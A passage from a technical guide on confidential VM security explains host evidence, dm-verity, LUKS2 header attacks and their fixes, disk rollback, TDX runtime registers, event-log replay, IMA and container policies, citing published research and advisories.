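AMD's and Intel's threat models also exclude some attackers who can physically tamper with the machine. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD says it plans no fix for one such attack because its threat model doesn't cover it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that some of these attacks require equipment costing less than $1,000, and that researchers have used them to extract attestation keys. Yet an attestation report doesn't show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or at its operator's home.

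Their answer is data centre execution assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from a TPM. The full version is for a bare-metal server, where a customer rents the whole machine and installs the hypervisor. It binds the host's evidence to the guest's as follows:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and a program that provides a virtual TPM. It extends their hashes into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
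2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values.
3. The physical TPM signs a statement that identifies this key. A certificate from the cloud provider shows that the physical TPM belongs to one of its own machines.
4. The guest puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX report.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, signatures and nonce, confirms the hash of the key, and compares the guest's boot measurements in the virtual TPM with those in the TDX report.

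The design is meant to stop an operator who runs the guest at home and forwards its TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. Boot measurements alone wouldn't reveal this, because two machines with the same software produce the same values. But if the operator modifies the cloud server's host software to answer a distant guest's TPM requests, registers 17 and 18 change and the signing key stops working.

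DCEA requires the verifier to trust the cloud provider to guard its buildings and to certify only TPMs inside them. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation from attacking its own servers than it could gain. They add that if the TPM evidence is false, the user still has the ordinary protection of the confidential VM.

The evidence is weaker on an ordinary rented confidential VM, where the provider runs both the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The tenant has only the provider's claim that the guest is in its data centre, and no independent hardware evidence identifies the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. SEV-SNP lacks the runtime registers needed for the final comparison.

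On bare metal, knowing the hypervisor also helps against attacks like Heckler, since a verifier can refuse a host that started with attack code. But the hypervisor's hash has the same limits as a guest's launch measurement. A verifier who relies on host evidence must also trust the hypervisor and host kernel again, which confidential VMs were designed to avoid. Host evidence is therefore better as an extra condition than as a reason to accept a guest with missing firmware fixes.

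Intel offers simpler host evidence, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an organisation signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to it. This would let a verifier detect a machine that the expected organisation does not own, such as one in someone's garage, but the statement does not cover the hypervisor running on the processor.

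## Tying disks to the launch measurement

The host also supplies the guest's disks and can edit them before the guest starts, between restarts and while it is running. SEV-SNP protects only memory and registers, so software has to protect stored data, as Asad and colleagues explain. A guest with the expected firmware, kernel, initrd and command line can therefore have a matching launch measurement and still mount a root filesystem to which the host has added a hidden login.

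Hashing the whole disk at boot would be slow, and the host could change the disk afterwards. Linux's dm-verity feature instead checks each piece of the disk as the guest reads it.

### How dm-verity checks a disk

dm-verity divides a disk into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes. Before deployment, a tool called veritysetup hashes every block and packs the hashes into new blocks. It then hashes those blocks, and repeats this until a single block is left. The hash of that last block is the root hash. The other hashes form a tree, which can sit on the same disk as the data or on a second one. The host may control both disks. As the Linux kernel documentation explains in *dm-verity*, only the root hash has to come from a trusted place.

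Take a disk with four blocks, B0 to B3, and suppose that a hash block has room for only two hashes. The notation is the same as for the launch measurement, except that H is now SHA-256:

```
N0 = H(B0) ‖ H(B1)        N1 = H(B2) ‖ H(B3)
T  = H(N0) ‖ H(N1)
R  = H(T)                 (the root hash)
```

When a program reads B2, the kernel makes three comparisons:

1. It hashes B2 and compares the result with the first half of N1.
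2. It hashes N1 and compares the result with the second half of T.
3. It hashes T and compares the result with R.

If the host adds a login to B2, step 1 fails. If it also corrects the hash in N1, step 2 fails, and if it corrects T as well, step 3 fails. It can't correct R, because the guest keeps R in private memory. When a comparison fails, the program gets an error instead of the data. The deployer can also configure the kernel to panic or restart.

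A hash block holds 128 SHA-256 hashes, and the kernel mixes a fixed public value, the salt, into each one. A 10 GB filesystem has about 2.4 million blocks, so its hash tree has four levels and takes up 79 MB.

### From the root hash to the launch measurement

SNPGuard puts the disk's dm-verity root hash on the kernel's command line. With measured direct boot, the launch measurement already covers the command line and the initrd. The initrd uses this hash to set up dm-verity, and the kernel then checks every block it reads from the disk against it.

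Suppose somebody replaces a library on the root filesystem. If they also put a new root hash on the command line, the launch measurement changes. If they keep the old root hash, the measurement stays the same, but the guest can't read the altered blocks. The launch measurement therefore covers the root filesystem indirectly. Storing the root hash in the initrd has the same effect, as long as the launch measurement covers the initrd.

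An older version of the disk has a different root hash, so the host can't use it with a newer command line. The host can still start the complete old version, including its command line, so the verifier has to reject that version's measurement. The protection is weaker if the initrd reads the root hash from the disk and checks only that the hash has a valid signature. The host can then choose any image that the deployer ever signed, without changing the measurement.

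dm-verity disks are read-only, but most systems need to write temporary files and logs. *SNPGuard* copies directories such as /tmp and /var into memory during boot, where the processor protects them and where they disappear at shutdown. dm-verity also doesn't hide anything from the host, so the tool deletes the SSH login keys from the image, and the guest generates new ones each time it starts.

An inference server can often run this way because it only reads its programs and weights, and a service that promises not to keep prompts has little reason to store anything permanently.

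### Encrypted disks and keys released after attestation

A service that stores conversation histories or uploaded files needs a disk it can write to. Linux usually encrypts such disks with a kernel feature called dm-crypt, and manages the keys with LUKS (Linux Unified Key Setup). The key can't be in the initrd, which the host can read, so somebody has to send it once the guest is running. SNPGuard does this in the middle of the boot:

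1. The owner encrypts the disk and gives it to the host. The guest boots as far as the initrd and waits.
2. The initrd sends the owner an attestation report bound to the owner's nonce and a temporary public key.
3. The owner checks the report, encrypts the disk key so that only this guest can decrypt it, and sends it.
4. The initrd unlocks the disk and starts the system stored there.

If the host altered the initrd to steal the key, the launch measurement would change and the owner would not send the key. Other systems seal the key to a virtual TPM, which releases it only if certain runtime registers hold the expected values.

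Neither method makes the launch measurement identify what is on the disk. In SNPGuard's protocol, the owner proves their identity to the guest by supplying the right key. But a host could attach a disk it had encrypted itself and pose as the owner by supplying that disk's key. The guest would then run the host's software with the expected launch measurement. The owner would notice when they tried to log in, but a user who checks only the measurement would not. An inference service can avoid this by keeping its programs on a dm-verity disk and encrypting only its data, or by building the owner's public key into the initrd and requiring the owner's signature on the disk key.

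### What encryption leaves unprotected

By default, LUKS2, the current version of the format, encrypts with AES-XTS, which turns each disk sector into the same number of bytes of ciphertext. That leaves no room for an authentication tag, a value calculated with a secret key that would reveal a change. If the host alters some ciphertext, 16 bytes or more decrypt to garbage and the kernel passes them on without an error. The host can't choose the garbage, but it can choose which part of the disk to corrupt. Red Hat points out in *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (May 2026) that dm-crypt does not rearrange data on the disk. A host with a copy of the same public operating system image can therefore guess where important files are.

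The host can also record ciphertext and restore it later. The old data then decrypts correctly, and with AES-XTS the host can restore pieces as small as 16 bytes. It can also learn something just by watching, because writing the same data to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. In a 2023 Linux kernel mailing list discussion, *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, one developer objected that LUKS was designed for stored data, not for a disk whose traffic an attacker can observe.

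Authenticated encryption adds the missing tags. The release notes for version 2.0.0 of cryptsetup, the standard tool for LUKS, describe its implementation. Each tag covers a sector's data and number, so the host can't alter or move a sector undetected. The tags take up disk space, and a journal that keeps data and tags consistent means writing everything twice. According to the release notes, an attacker can still restore an old sector together with its old tag. The manual for cryptsetup 2.8.1 still lists the feature as experimental.

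Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-Store*, measured how fast virtual machines could read from a fast local disk under each form of protection:

| Protection | Ordinary VM (GB/s) | Confidential VM (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.41 | 6.56 |
| LUKS, AES-XTS | 10.33 | 4.10 |
| LUKS, AES-XTS with SHA-256 tags | 5.94 | 4.11 |
| LUKS, AEGIS-128 (authenticated) | 8.14 | 5.07 |
| dm-verity | 3.42 | 2.53 |

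In the confidential VM, the tags did not slow reads at all, though the journal's overhead is greatest for writes. dm-verity was the slowest option, although SNPGuard's developers had thought it might outperform authenticated encryption. The advantage of dm-verity is that anyone with the image can calculate the root hash and compare it with the measured one, without knowing a secret.

### Disk headers that the host could rewrite

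The header at the start of a LUKS2 disk determines how the guest decrypts everything else, but sector tags don't protect it. The header contains one or more keyslots, each with a copy of the volume key, which encrypts the data. Each copy is encrypted under a passphrase or another secret. A plain-text section specifies the cipher for each keyslot and for the data. A checksum catches accidental damage, but the host can edit the text and calculate a new checksum.

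One of the ciphers that LUKS2 accepts, cipher_null-ecb, returns its input unchanged. In October 2025, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* that eight confidential computing systems could be made to use it. The attack was simple:

1. The host prepares a disk whose header names the null cipher for both the keyslot and the data.
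2. The guest tries to open the disk with its secret passphrase. The null cipher ignores the passphrase, so any passphrase works.
3. The guest takes the successful opening as proof that this is its own encrypted disk.
4. The host reads everything the guest writes, and the guest reads whatever the host put there.

In dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TEEs, the leaked data included the keys for its encrypted WireGuard network connections, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59054*. Contrast treated any disk with a LUKS header as left over from before a restart and tried to open it. Contrast's advisory, which Corgea reproduces, doesn't count damage to integrity in its assessment because the disks already had no integrity protection.

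| System | Fix |
| --- | --- |
| Flashbots tdx-init | Authentication code over the header |
| Fortanix Salmiac | Authentication code over the header |
| Edgeless Constellation | Checks on the header's fields |
| Oasis ROFL | Checks on the header's fields |
| dstack | Checks on the header's fields |
| Cosmian VM | Checks on the header's fields |
| Secret Network | Checks on the header's fields |
| Edgeless Contrast | Newer cryptsetup, then a checked copy of the header in guest memory |

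Trail of Bits also notified Confidential Containers, whose disk feature was still in development. The company knew of no real-world attacks. The company's timeline dates the first discovery to 8 October and cryptsetup's fix to 19 October, but cryptsetup's log shows that version 2.8.1, which contains the fix, came out on 19 August.

Cryptsetup 2.8.1 fixes only part of the problem. According to its release notes, a keyslot with a null cipher now opens only with an empty passphrase. The data can still have a null cipher. A host that has seen a header the guest created can leave the keyslot unchanged, set the data's cipher to null and return the disk. The guest's passphrase opens the keyslot as usual, and the guest then writes its secrets to the disk unencrypted.

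A host can also attack more subtly by editing the header to make Linux use a slower software version of AES. The disk works normally, but this version looks values up in tables, and the host can recover the key by watching which parts of the processor's cache it touches. Wichelmann, Wilke and Eisenbarth of the University of Lübeck described this attack in an earlier report to cryptsetup, *Unsigned header allows attacker to choose vulnerable AES implementation*, and suggested that the LUKS2 format include a way to verify the header.

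cryptsetup's maintainers told Trail of Bits that LUKS was not meant to provide integrity in this setting and that they needed null ciphers for backward compatibility. Some users create an unencrypted container first and encrypt it later. The maintainers have held this position for years. When cryptsetup 1.6.8 closed the same hole in the older LUKS1 format, after a 2015 security bulletin from the Qubes operating system, its release notes stated that LUKS provided only confidentiality and that a properly configured system needed separate integrity protection. The eight systems relied on a guarantee that LUKS never offered. But LUKS2 had also lacked the restriction that protected LUKS1 users, and the developer who added it wrote that the old behaviour could "create a false sense of security".

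### Checking the header

Whichever check a guest uses, it has to copy the header into its own memory first and tell cryptsetup to open the disk with that copy, known as a detached header. Otherwise the host could show a good header during the check and a bad one a moment later. Trail of Bits describes three checks:

- **Authentication code.** The guest calculates a code over the whole header with a secret key when it creates the disk, and checks it before each opening. Any edit fails. Trail of Bits recommends this where possible. The guest needs the secret before it opens the disk, so the secret has to come from the same attested exchange as the disk key.
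- **Field checks.** The guest accepts only the expected values, such as one keyslot, AES-XTS for both keyslot and data, and no unexpected flags. This works for existing disks, but the developer has to anticipate every dangerous setting.
- **Measurement.** The guest removes the random salts and digests, which differ on every disk, and extends a hash of the rest into a runtime register. A key server can then refuse a guest whose disk has the wrong settings. This is useful only if somebody checks that register before releasing the key.

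None of these prevents the host from restoring an old header together with the old disk. An old header can contain a keyslot that the owner has since removed, so a leaked passphrase could work again.

### Restoring an old copy of a disk

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) gives the example of a service that allows ten guesses at a PIN and keeps the count on disk. The host copies the disk, lets an attacker make some guesses, crashes the guest, restores the copy and starts again. This gives the attacker unlimited guesses without the host decrypting or forging anything. On an inference server, restoring an old copy of the disk could bring back deleted conversations or a revoked user's access.

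Encrypted and authenticated data can still be old. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) separates authenticity (the data came from a trusted party) from freshness (the data is the latest version). A running guest can check freshness by keeping the current hashes in its own memory, but a crash erases them. Chu and colleagues point out that the restarted guest can't distinguish a disk restored to an older version from one left by an ordinary crash.

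Something outside the host's control therefore has to remember the latest state. Confidential VMs have no hardware counter for this, according to Sommer and colleagues. Counters in Intel's older SGX technology take 60 to 250 milliseconds to update and wear out within days of heavy use. Researchers have built two kinds of substitute:

- **Copies on other machines.** Rollbaccine sends disk writes to a backup and restores lost data from it after an attack, with no changes to the application. It cost at most 19% in most of the tests, but throughput fell by 71% in a simulated mail server, which often waits for its data to reach the disk.
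- **An outside counter.** CVM-Store records version numbers with a trusted external service and compares them with the disk after a restart. The deployer can set the interval between updates from 1 to 281 milliseconds. A crash can then take the data back only as far as the last confirmed update.

A counter alone can detect a restored disk but can't recover the missing data, so the host can still stop the service. It also hinders administrators who restore a backup for good reasons. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes allowing such restores under a policy and recording each one in a log that reveals tampering.

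### Which remedy meets which threat

The threats in this table come from Red Hat's scenarios, except for the altered header, which is the problem Trail of Bits found.

| What the host does | Remedy | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads or copies the disk | Encryption, with the key released after attestation | The host can compare many versions of each sector |
| Supplies a disk encrypted with a key it knows | Signed evidence that the key was created in a trusted environment | Standard tools don't yet preserve this evidence |
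| Unlocks the real disk from other software | A key tied to the kernel, initrd and command line | Any shell that the approved initrd can open |
| Alters the header | A checked, detached header | Old headers that were once valid |
| Alters stored data | dm-verity for read-only data, authenticated encryption for the rest | Old data with valid tags |
| Restores old data | No persistent storage, or a counter or copy elsewhere | Red Hat knows of no good mechanism in standard Linux |
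| Watches reads and writes | None in standard Linux | The host learns which parts of the disk the guest uses |

A service without persistent storage avoids most of these problems, because a dm-verity disk with public contents holds no secrets for the host to steal and no saved changes to roll back. A service that must keep data should check the disk header and use authenticated encryption, and its operators should decide whether it can tolerate the host restoring an older copy of the disk. Contrast added the header check and authenticated encryption in version 1.13.0.

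The initrd can undo these protections by falling back to an unverified disk. *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2025) describes an attack on machines that keep the disk key in a TPM. The attacker swaps the disk for another with the same identifier. The key in the TPM doesn't unlock the substitute disk, so the initrd prompts for a password, and the attacker enters the one for that disk. The machine boots from it with the expected values still in the TPM's registers, so a program on the substitute disk can get the real key from the TPM. In a confidential VM, the host could enter the password through the emulated console. openSUSE's initrd now extends a value derived from the opened disk's key into a register, and halts if the register doesn't match the predicted value.

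Several other mistakes leave a disk unprotected even though the verifier sees the expected measurement:

- The measured command line contains systemd.verity=no. This switches off the component of systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems, that sets up dm-verity from the root hash.
- dm-verity runs with ignore_corruption, which logs altered blocks but still returns them, or with check_at_most_once, which checks a data block only the first time the kernel reads it. A hostile host can serve the right block once and a different one later.
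- The system accepts any kind of partition. Most systemd tools that handle disk images do so by default, on the assumption that something else has already checked the image. A deployer can set a policy that requires dm-verity or encryption for particular partitions.
- The TPM releases the key on the basis of registers 4 and 7 alone. Red Hat warns that every machine with the same operating system image and Secure Boot settings has the same values there, so an attacker can boot a copy with their own login and ask for the key.
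- The initrd formats any blank disk it finds and carries on. A host can then erase the service's stored state, including a count of failed password attempts, by attaching an empty disk.

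## Runtime registers and event logs for software loaded later

A dm-verity root hash on the command line fixes the contents of a disk before the guest starts. This works for an image that the deployer builds once and replaces as a whole, but not for software the deployer can't name in advance, such as a kernel the guest picks from its own disk or a program an administrator installs a week later. The guest can instead record each item, as it loads, in a runtime register that the attestation report includes. Recording an item doesn't stop it from loading, so the verifier still has to refuse a guest that loaded the wrong software.

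### The extend operation

Software in the guest can't write a value of its choice into a runtime register. It can only extend the register with the hash of a new event, such as the loading of a kernel:

```
new value = H( old value ‖ hash of the event )
```

On TDX, H is SHA-384, and Intel specifies four registers that each start as 48 zero bytes. Let Z be those zero bytes, and let a and b be the hashes of two events. A register that records a and then b ends at H(H(Z ‖ a) ‖ b). Recording them in the opposite order gives H(H(Z ‖ b) ‖ a), an unrelated value. Each register preserves only the order of its own events. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) points out that swapping two events that go to different registers changes neither register's value.

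To erase b, an attacker would have to return the register to H(Z ‖ a), and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash. A TDX register returns to zero only when the host rebuilds the guest, which also restarts the record from the measured firmware. Physical TPMs have been weaker here, and Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that reset the chip while the computer kept running and then sent it measurements that looked clean. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence in which the machine first extends the register with a secret from the verifier. An attacker who compromises the machine later doesn't know the secret and can't calculate the value that a clean machine would report.

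A register stays the same size however many events it records, and nobody can work out from its value what those events were. The guest therefore keeps an event log and sends it with the report.

### What each register holds

The TDX registers are modeled on those of a TPM, which has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs). By convention, PCRs 0 to 7 describe the platform and PCRs 8 to 15 describe the operating system. The UEFI specification maps the PCRs onto TDX's smaller set of registers, and Intel's *TdxMeasurementLib header file* (2025) cites that mapping for guest firmware. Arm CCA has four Realm Extensible Measurements (REMs) in addition to its initial measurement, and Rust Digger's *The Realm Measurements Log* proposes the same mapping for the REMs. The last column shows what Google Cloud records on its TDX machines.

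| TPM | TDX | Arm CCA | Contents on Google Cloud's TDX machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCR 0 | MRTD | Initial measurement | Guest firmware |
| PCRs 1 and 7 | RTMR 0 | REM 0 | Memory description, ACPI tables, Secure Boot settings |
| PCRs 2 to 6 | RTMR 1 | REM 1 | Bootloader (GRUB or shim) |
| PCRs 8 to 15 | RTMR 2 | REM 2 | Kernel and its command line |
| None on TDX; PCR 16 upwards on Arm | RTMR 3 | REM 3 | Whatever the customer's own programs extend |

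Which register records the kernel depends on what loads it. On Google's machines, GRUB loads the kernel, so it is recorded in RTMR 2. If the firmware starts a unified kernel image directly, it treats the image as a UEFI program, like a bootloader, and records it in RTMR 1. Rezabek and colleagues list the kernel and initrd under RTMR 1. A verifier who assumes that one provider's layout applies to another may look for the kernel in the wrong register.

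RTMR 3 stays at zero unless guest software uses it, for instance to record a container's configuration. By default, none of the four registers includes a measurement of the root filesystem, though RTMR 2 covers it indirectly if the kernel command line contains a dm-verity root hash.

### Software TPMs on SEV-SNP

SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so a guest has to get them from a software TPM. How trustworthy those registers are depends on where the TPM runs.

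If the provider runs it outside the guest, the provider can extend whatever hashes a good boot would have produced. Google Cloud offers such a TPM with its SEV-SNP machines and records these items in it, among others:

| PCR | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A firmware version number and a code for the type of confidential VM |
| 4 | Bootloaders and other UEFI programs |
| 7 | Secure Boot switch, keys, and lists of accepted and refused programs |
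| 8 | GRUB's commands and the resulting kernel command line |
| 9 | Files that GRUB reads |
| 10 | Entries from IMA, Linux's file-level measurement |
| 14 | The keys that shim accepts in addition to the built-in ones |

PCR 0 normally identifies the firmware, but Google leaves the firmware's hash out of it so that routine rebuilds don't break customers' checks. Two firmware builds with the same version number can therefore produce the same PCR 0, and the verifier has to identify the firmware from the SEV-SNP launch measurement.

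A TPM inside the guest gives stronger evidence. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how a module like COCONUT-SVSM can use SEV-SNP's privilege levels to run the TPM at level 0, out of the kernel's reach. The launch measurement covers its code. The module puts a hash of the TPM's public key into an attestation report, and the verifier then accepts register values signed with the matching private key. The verifier must also check that the report came from level 0, because a malicious kernel could otherwise request a report for a fake TPM.

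A deployer whose cloud doesn't offer this can still pin all the software before launch, using QEMU's table of kernel hashes and a dm-verity root hash. This is also simpler for an inference image that never changes while it runs, because the verifier compares one value and doesn't have to parse a log.

### Checking a log with three events

Suppose a TDX guest has recorded three events in RTMR 2, and its log contains these entries:

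| Entry | Description | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Kernel | k |
| 2 | Initrd | i |
| 3 | Command line: root=/dev/vda ro | c |

The verifier appraises them as follows:

1. It checks the report's signature and nonce, and compares MRTD with the reference value for the firmware.
2. It replays the log, which means repeating the extensions in ordinary software:

```
R1 = H( Z  ‖ k )
R2 = H( R1 ‖ i )
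R3 = H( R2 ‖ c )
```

3. It compares R3 with RTMR 2 in the signed report. If they differ, the log is incomplete or altered, and the verifier stops.
4. It looks up k and i among its reference values, hashes the text of the command line to confirm that the result is c, and decides whether those options are acceptable.

It does the same for RTMR 0 and RTMR 1, and accepts the guest only if it recognises every entry.

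Suppose that the initrd also records a program from an unprotected disk before loading it. The log gains a fourth entry, "metrics agent", with hash x, and the replay ends at R4 = H(R3 ‖ x). The signed register also holds R4, because the guest did load the program. The replay succeeds, but the verifier has no reference value for x and should reject the guest. If the operator deletes the fourth entry before sending the log, the replay ends at R3 and no longer matches the register.

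It is easy to write a policy that checks for good entries and ignores the rest. An example policy in the documentation for Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, requires the expected MRTD and a log entry showing that Secure Boot is on. On its own, that policy would accept a log with any number of unknown programs, as long as one entry showed Secure Boot on.

strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces an Ubuntu computer's event log, which records 136 events that were extended into registers. The log begins with three informational entries that were not extended into any register, so a successful replay is no evidence that those three are genuine.

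### Missing and mislabelled entries

Replaying a log can't reveal an item that was never recorded, because both the register and the log lack it. Lacko and Švenda tested how closely the records of ordinary Linux systems match their documentation. They placed a program between a virtual machine and its software TPM to capture every command, and booted each systemd version from 245 to 258 a thousand times. The captured commands matched the logs, but some expected measurements were missing. NixOS systems with Linux 5.15 recorded nothing in PCR 9, where the kernel has put a hash of the initrd since version 5.17. On Fedora 43 with a unified kernel image, the command line did not appear in PCR 12, where the researchers expected it based on the documentation.

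Capturing TPM commands doesn't reveal unmeasured components either, because a boot stage sends no command for a component it doesn't measure. Somebody has to read the code of each boot stage and confirm that it records everything it loads.

The log entries may also be in several files. IMA keeps its own log, and since version 255 systemd has written its later measurements to /run/log/systemd/tpm2-measure.log. In Lacko and Švenda's tests, a verifier with only the firmware's log could not have reproduced PCR 10, 11 or 15.

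The log's descriptions are a separate weakness. The extend formula takes in only the hash, so an attacker can relabel the metrics agent as "kernel update" and the replay still matches. The verifier can check the command line because the log contains its full text, but for larger items the log usually has just a name. For example, OVMF labels its entry for the ACPI tables "ACPI DATA" but hashes the tables themselves, so the verifier can't reproduce the hash from the label. Rust Digger notes that programs seem to choose these labels arbitrarily, and that a verifier can usually look up the hash and ignore the label.

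### Why each component must be measured before it runs

The firmware hashes the next component before passing control to it, that component does the same for its successor, and so on. If a kernel instead recorded itself after starting, a malicious kernel could record the hash of a good one. The hardware measures the firmware, which gives the chain a starting point that no software in the guest can alter.

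A log might list the expected firmware, an unknown bootloader, and then the expected kernel and initrd. The bootloader's own entry is reliable because the firmware made it. The later entries aren't, because the bootloader could have extended the hash of a good kernel and started a different one. It could also have recorded nothing more or added events that never happened, but it can't remove the entry that identifies it. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* similarly notes that an attacker who gains control of the kernel can block future measurements but not erase earlier ones.

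A verifier therefore has to read the registers together. An unknown bootloader in RTMR 1 makes a perfect RTMR 2 worthless.

### Compromise after measurement

A program's hash describes its file at load time. Suppose the serving engine on the example server has a memory bug, and an attacker exploits it by sending a request containing code that the engine then runs. The guest loads no new file, so it records no event. The registers don't change, and a report with a fresh nonce still passes every check while the attacker reads other users' prompts.

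The processor won't necessarily prevent this. Cheng and colleagues explain that TDX protects the guest's execution from the host but doesn't otherwise guarantee that a program follows its intended path. They say that is up to the guest's owner, who can turn on existing defences such as Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology.

If the guest records programs as they start, an attacker who starts another program from disk may leave a trace. A client that checked the guest an hour earlier won't see that trace unless it requests a new report and log.

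### Recording files with IMA

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files before programs read or execute them, and normally extends the hashes into PCR 10. A policy determines which files it hashes. According to Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain*, the built-in tcb policy covers every program that runs, every file mapped into memory as code, and every file the root user opens for reading.

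That leaves a gap for software written in Python. If the example server's engine runs as an ordinary user, IMA records the Python interpreter, but the policy skips the engine's source files because the interpreter only reads them as data. If the engine runs as root, IMA records the source files but also has to hash the 140 GB of weights.

The verifier has to know which IMA policy was in force, and an administrator can load a new one while the guest is running. A 2026 Linux kernel change by Enrico Bravi makes IMA measure a newly written policy before loading it.

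IMA produces far more entries than the boot does. IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* gives about 50 events for a typical log from before the operating system starts. A reasonable IMA policy adds some 5,000 at boot, and the total can grow to 100,000. Programs start in parallel, so the order of the entries can differ between two boots of the same image. PCR 10 then has no single reference value, and the verifier must look up every hash. The documentation describes other complications that a verifier has to allow for:

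- IMA writes each log entry before it extends the register. A report requested in between comes with a log that has too many entries. The verifier should replay until the values match and discard the rest, which will count in the next report.
- If one program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing, the hash may not describe what the first program read. IMA marks such an entry with zeros in the log but extends the register with a string of ones, so a verifier who replays the zeros gets a mismatch.
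- Rechecking the whole log for every report is wasteful. The verifier can save the register value it last verified and replay only the new entries from there, until the guest restarts.

TDX poses a further obstacle because standard IMA was written for a TPM. Intel built a version that extends an RTMR instead, but warned that the code might never enter the standard kernel. In June 2025, the developer Gong Ruiqi proposed a general framework for connecting IMA to other hardware. Zohar (2025), in *IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework*, replied that it had to preserve existing security guarantees and that the TPM should stay the default. Bottomley objected that the proposal duplicated the kernel's shared interface for confidential VMs.

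IMA hashes files as programs open them but does not examine what the programs then do in memory, so Intel overstates its reach by presenting it as a way to prove a guest's integrity at runtime. For an inference server with a read-only disk, a single dm-verity root hash covers every file on that disk, including Python source. IMA's noisy log is worth accepting mainly where administrators install or update software in a running guest.

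### The register files in Linux 6.16

Since version 6.16, Linux has offered TDX's measurement registers to programs as files. The interface's documentation in the Linux kernel (2025) explains that reading the file for an RTMR returns its current value and writing to it extends the register. The write must be exactly 48 bytes long. MRTD has a file too, but it is read-only. A startup script could record a settings file in RTMR 3 like this:

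```
sha384sum settings.json | cut -d' ' -f1 | xxd -r -p \
  > /sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements/rtmr3:sha384
```

The script has to run this before any program reads the settings. It also has to write its own log entry, because these files come with no log. Writing the entry before extending the register, as IMA does, avoids a moment when the register contains an event that is missing from the log. All four RTMRs accept writes, so a faulty script can also extend RTMR 0 without logging it, which makes every later replay fail until the host rebuilds the guest.

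*virt: arm-cca-guest* (Mujawar, April 2026) proposed similar files for Arm's REMs, which hold SHA-256 or SHA-512 values depending on the realm. The kernel developer Jason Gunthorpe (2026) asked what use the files were, given that they provided "extendable measurements with no log" and returned values without a signature. Both objections also apply to the TDX files. A value read from such a file may be useful to software inside the guest, but a remote verifier needs the signed report. Suzuki Poulose (2026), replying for the Arm patches, said the planned use was to support measurements by UEFI firmware. That firmware passes its log to Linux through an ACPI table called CCEL.

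### The log as untrusted input

The log itself is unsigned, so whoever delivers it can change it. Replay detects altered hashes, but the verifier's software has to parse the log before replaying it. Rust Digger describes a design for Arm in which the host creates the initial log and places it in the guest's memory without measuring its contents. The guest's firmware and kernel then have to safely handle any false lengths and addresses in it.

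Google's go-attestation, a library for checking TPM evidence, misread the lists of approved program hashes that Secure Boot settings bring into an event log, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12681* (2026). Each list can begin with a header for the vendor's use. The parser failed to skip this header and added its bytes to the verifier's trusted hashes. An attacker could put the hash of a malicious bootloader in the header, and the verifier might then accept the bootloader. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10.

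pkg.go.dev's *Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes an older flaw in go-attestation that did not depend on a parsing error. The library could accept a signed TPM statement that covered only some of the PCRs, or none, and then replay the log against a full set of PCR values that had arrived with the statement. An attacker could invent a log, calculate the matching values and send both, and the replay would succeed. Version 0.4.0 fixed this. A verifier who writes their own replay code also has to check that the signature covers every register value the code uses.

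## Container images and policies

A runtime register can record each container as it starts, but the record comes too late if the host adds a container after the verifier has released a key or a prompt. The host has many opportunities to do this on a container platform, because its software decides which containers run and when.

A container image packages a program with its libraries as a stack of filesystem layers, which a server called a registry stores and distributes. On confidential container platforms, each pod runs in its own confidential VM, and every VM starts from the same generic guest image. This image contains a program called the agent. After launch, a host program called the shim sends the agent instructions, such as to mount certain layers or to create a container that runs a certain command. The launch measurement is final before the first instruction arrives, so it is the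 same whether the guest goes on to run the example server's engine or a program that logs every prompt.

In *Parma*, Johnson, Volos and colleagues (2023) describe Microsoft's design for confidential containers on Azure Container Instances. They considered moving the shim into the guest, but then the provider could no longer manage the containers. The customers of a bank using the service, for example, would also still have to trust the bank to send only the expected commands. Requesting another attestation report doesn't help either, because the host can behave well until the key server has checked the report and then load a malicious container.

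A deployer can avoid the problem by putting the containers on a dm-verity disk and removing the agent's ability to take instructions. Each workload then needs its own guest image and reference value. Platforms that serve many customers instead keep the generic image and give each guest a policy that limits what the host can request.

### From policy to attestation report

The usual procedure has seven steps:

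1. The owner writes a policy that lists the permitted images, commands, mounts and environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts), and calculates the policy's hash.
2. The owner sends the policy to the orchestrator along with the deployment.
3. The host starts the generic guest and puts the policy's hash in the host-data field.
4. The host passes the policy itself to the guest.
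5. Measured software in the guest hashes the policy and compares the result with the host-data field. If they differ, it refuses to continue.
6. The agent checks each instruction from the host against the policy and rejects any that the policy doesn't permit.
7. The verifier compares both the launch measurement and the host-data field with their expected values.

The Confidential Containers project, which develops open-source software for running Kubernetes pods in confidential VMs, lists the fields and their sizes in its *Initdata Specification*. The host cuts off the end of a hash that is too long for the field and adds zeros to one that is too short. The last column shows the result for a 48-byte SHA-384 hash.

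| Platform | Field | Size | What the field holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD SEV-SNP | HOST_DATA | 32 bytes | First 32 bytes of the hash |
| Intel TDX | MRCONFIGID | 48 bytes | The whole hash |
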